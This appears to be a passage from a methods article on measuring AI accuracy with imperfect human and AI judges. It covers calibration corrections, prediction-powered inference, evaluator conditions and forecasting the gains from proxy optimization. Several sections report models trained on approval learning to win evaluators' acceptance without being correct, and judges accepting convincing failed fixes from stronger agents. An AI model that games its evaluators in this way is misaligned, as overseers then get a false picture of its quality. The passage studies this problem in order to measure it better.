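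Dividing by *T* − *F* makes the corrected estimate less precise when evaluators are poor. With 1,000 verdicts and 100 calibration outputs of each kind, the first example has a standard error of 4.8 points and an interval from about 57% to 76%. In the second, even if new calibration data show that *F* is now 0.6, the standard error is 12 points and the interval runs from about 9% to 58%. *Who Drifted* (2026) makes the related point that calibration can correct an AI judge's leniency but cannot improve its ability to tell good outputs from bad.

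It is often better to skip the correction and estimate accuracy directly from the labels. In the first example, checking 200 randomly chosen outputs against the truth would give a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 4.8 points from correcting 1,000 verdicts with 200 calibration labels. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena data and found direct human labelling more precise in every case. On an easier benchmark, a corrected AI judge did better than direct labelling.

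The correction also assumes that *T* and *F* are the same for the calibration outputs and the new ones. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that people normally use the same judge and prompt for both. Training on approval can break this assumption, as it did in Zhou's experiment. Correcting the final approval rate with the judge's error rates from before training would have given an accuracy of 92% instead of 20%.

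The size of this mistake follows from the formula. If training changes the two rates by Δ*T* and Δ*F*, and *a* is the new accuracy, the old rates overestimate accuracy by

$$\frac{a\,\Delta T + (1-a)\,\Delta F}{T-F}$$

where *T* and *F* in the denominator are the old rates. In the worked example this is 0.20/0.60, or 33 points, although the evaluator's errors raised approval by only 20 points. The correction amplifies the change it fails to account for.

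Reusing old error rates can make estimates worse even when researchers are only comparing successive versions of a product. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examined 35 coding agents that had tried to fix the same 250 software bugs. Three fixed AI judges assessed each attempt without seeing the test results that determined whether it was correct. One judge's false positive rate ranged from 7.5% to 95%, depending on the agent. For 20 pairs of older and newer versions, the judges' raw verdicts gave differences in accuracy that were off by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting the newer version's approval rate with the older version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points.

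All three judges accepted failed fixes more often when they came from more capable agents, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. Better agents may make more convincing mistakes, but faulty tests that reject correct fixes could also produce this pattern. The result is also only an association, since the agents differed in many ways.

Comparisons between unrelated models have the same weakness. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a set of biology questions on which one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put the more accurate model 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's discrimination was about 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Fiedler recommends reporting error rates and discrimination separately for each model, with intervals, and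 weakening the conclusion when discrimination is low or differs between models.

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption by using labels on outputs from the policy under study. In its simplest form, it takes the approval rate on all of the policy's outputs and subtracts the perceived-actual gap in a random labelled sample of them. A version that adjusts the weight given to the judge was the most reliable of the methods Fiedler tested, but it still overestimated the difference in biology. The method may also save little labelling. When Li checked 80 tasks for both versions of an agent, adding the judges' verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5% compared with the labels alone.

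A small labelled sample can at least show whether an old calibration still works. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrated an AI judge on one policy and then tested whether its corrected scores matched GPT-5's scores on average for four others. The corrected scores passed this test for three policies but were 0.31 too high for the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful. Because the study treated GPT-5's scores as the true ones, it does not show that the method recovers human judgments.

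### Time, pay, expertise and simulated raters

Evaluators' error rates depend on the conditions they work under. Wen and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues both set short time limits and did not vary them. Having evaluators rate outputs from before and after training, with both short and long time limits, would show whether they miss mistakes because the mistakes are hard to find or only because finding them takes time.

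The way a study pays evaluators affects how readily they accept answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* explains that the best threshold for accepting an answer depends on how valuable each kind of correct judgment is and how bad each kind of error is. Palod and colleagues paid a bonus of $0.25 for every correct judgment, so participants did best by accepting any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, it is best to accept only answers that seem at least 75% likely to be right. A false positive rate from a study that pays equally for both kinds of correct judgment may therefore be too high for users who have more to lose from accepting a wrong answer.

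It may also be too low for users of a very accurate assistant. Someone who knows an assistant is right 90% of the time has good reason to accept its answers without much checking, and will then accept most of its mistakes. Studies that show people equal numbers of right and wrong answers don't reproduce this effect.

Expertise also affects reliability, because people who can solve a problem depend less on the model's explanation. When Palod and colleagues showed only the answer, participants who said they immediately knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly. Accuracy was 47% both for those who thought they might solve the problem with more time and for those who said they could not solve it. These groups are small and self-reported. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates persuasion from prior agreement by counting acceptance only when a person's first decision differed from the AI's.

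Evaluators can also improve. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a training session raised analysts' *d*′ for spotting AI-generated images by 0.36, with no significant change in their criterion. Researchers should therefore mix outputs from before and after the model's training instead of showing raters one set first.

Simulated raters are cheap, but they need to be validated because they may be easier to please than people, as the simulated customer in Liang and colleagues' shop appeared to be. High overall agreement with people is not enough, because an overall rate can miss a rise in one kind of error. In Cai and colleagues' study, the judges accepted many more wrong answers while their overall accuracy barely changed. Researchers should compare a simulated rater's true and false positive rates with people's, on outputs from before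 and after training. Asking one model to play a hundred raters doesn't provide a hundred independent opinions, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

### Forecasting gains from repeated ratings

Repeated ratings of existing outputs can help predict whether optimizing a proxy will please people. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with a pool of outputs that each have a proxy score and at least two human ratings. They imitate mild optimization by giving outputs with higher proxy scores more weight. If *K* is the KL divergence between the reweighted pool and the original one, the rise in the average human rating is approximately

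$$A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

Written in terms of *d* = √*K*, this is the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-*n*. The difference is that Choi and colleagues calculate the coefficients before any optimization. Let *Z* be the proxy score in standard deviations from its mean, and *J* the human rating minus its mean. Then

$$A = \sqrt{2}\,\mathbb{E}[JZ], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[JZ^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathbb{E}[JZ]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3]$$

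where 𝔼 is the average over the pool. *A* measures how closely human ratings follow the proxy. *B* measures how the gain bends as selection gets stronger, and a negative value means that it starts to level off. For instance, if the proxy and human ratings have a correlation of 0.5, *A* is 0.71 standard deviations of the human ratings. At *K* = 0.10 the first term then predicts a gain of 0.22 standard deviations.

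Choi and colleagues estimated the coefficients on 30% of the outputs in each dataset and forecast the gain on the rest. The datasets covered summaries, translations and stories, and the proxy was one of the human raters or, in one test, GPT-4o. At *K* = 0.10, the average forecast error was between 4% and 17% of the actual gain. A forecast based only on how consistent the ratings were was much less accurate, and with GPT-4o as the proxy it was worse than predicting no gain. Adding a second expert rating per summary reduced the average error in *B* by about 30%.

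These are forecasts of human ratings, and a second rating does not remove a bias that most raters share. Part of a predicted gain could therefore be a wider gap between how good the outputs look to raters and how good they are.

The method also covers only very gentle optimization. Choi and colleagues checked it mainly up to *K* = 0.10, but picking the better of two outputs already gives a *K* of about 0.19. In their one test with a trained policy, they trained it with DPO and used a second reward model in place of people. Training achieved about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have produced at the same divergence. The forecast was off by 0.017 on average, only slightly better than the 0.021 error from predicting no gain.
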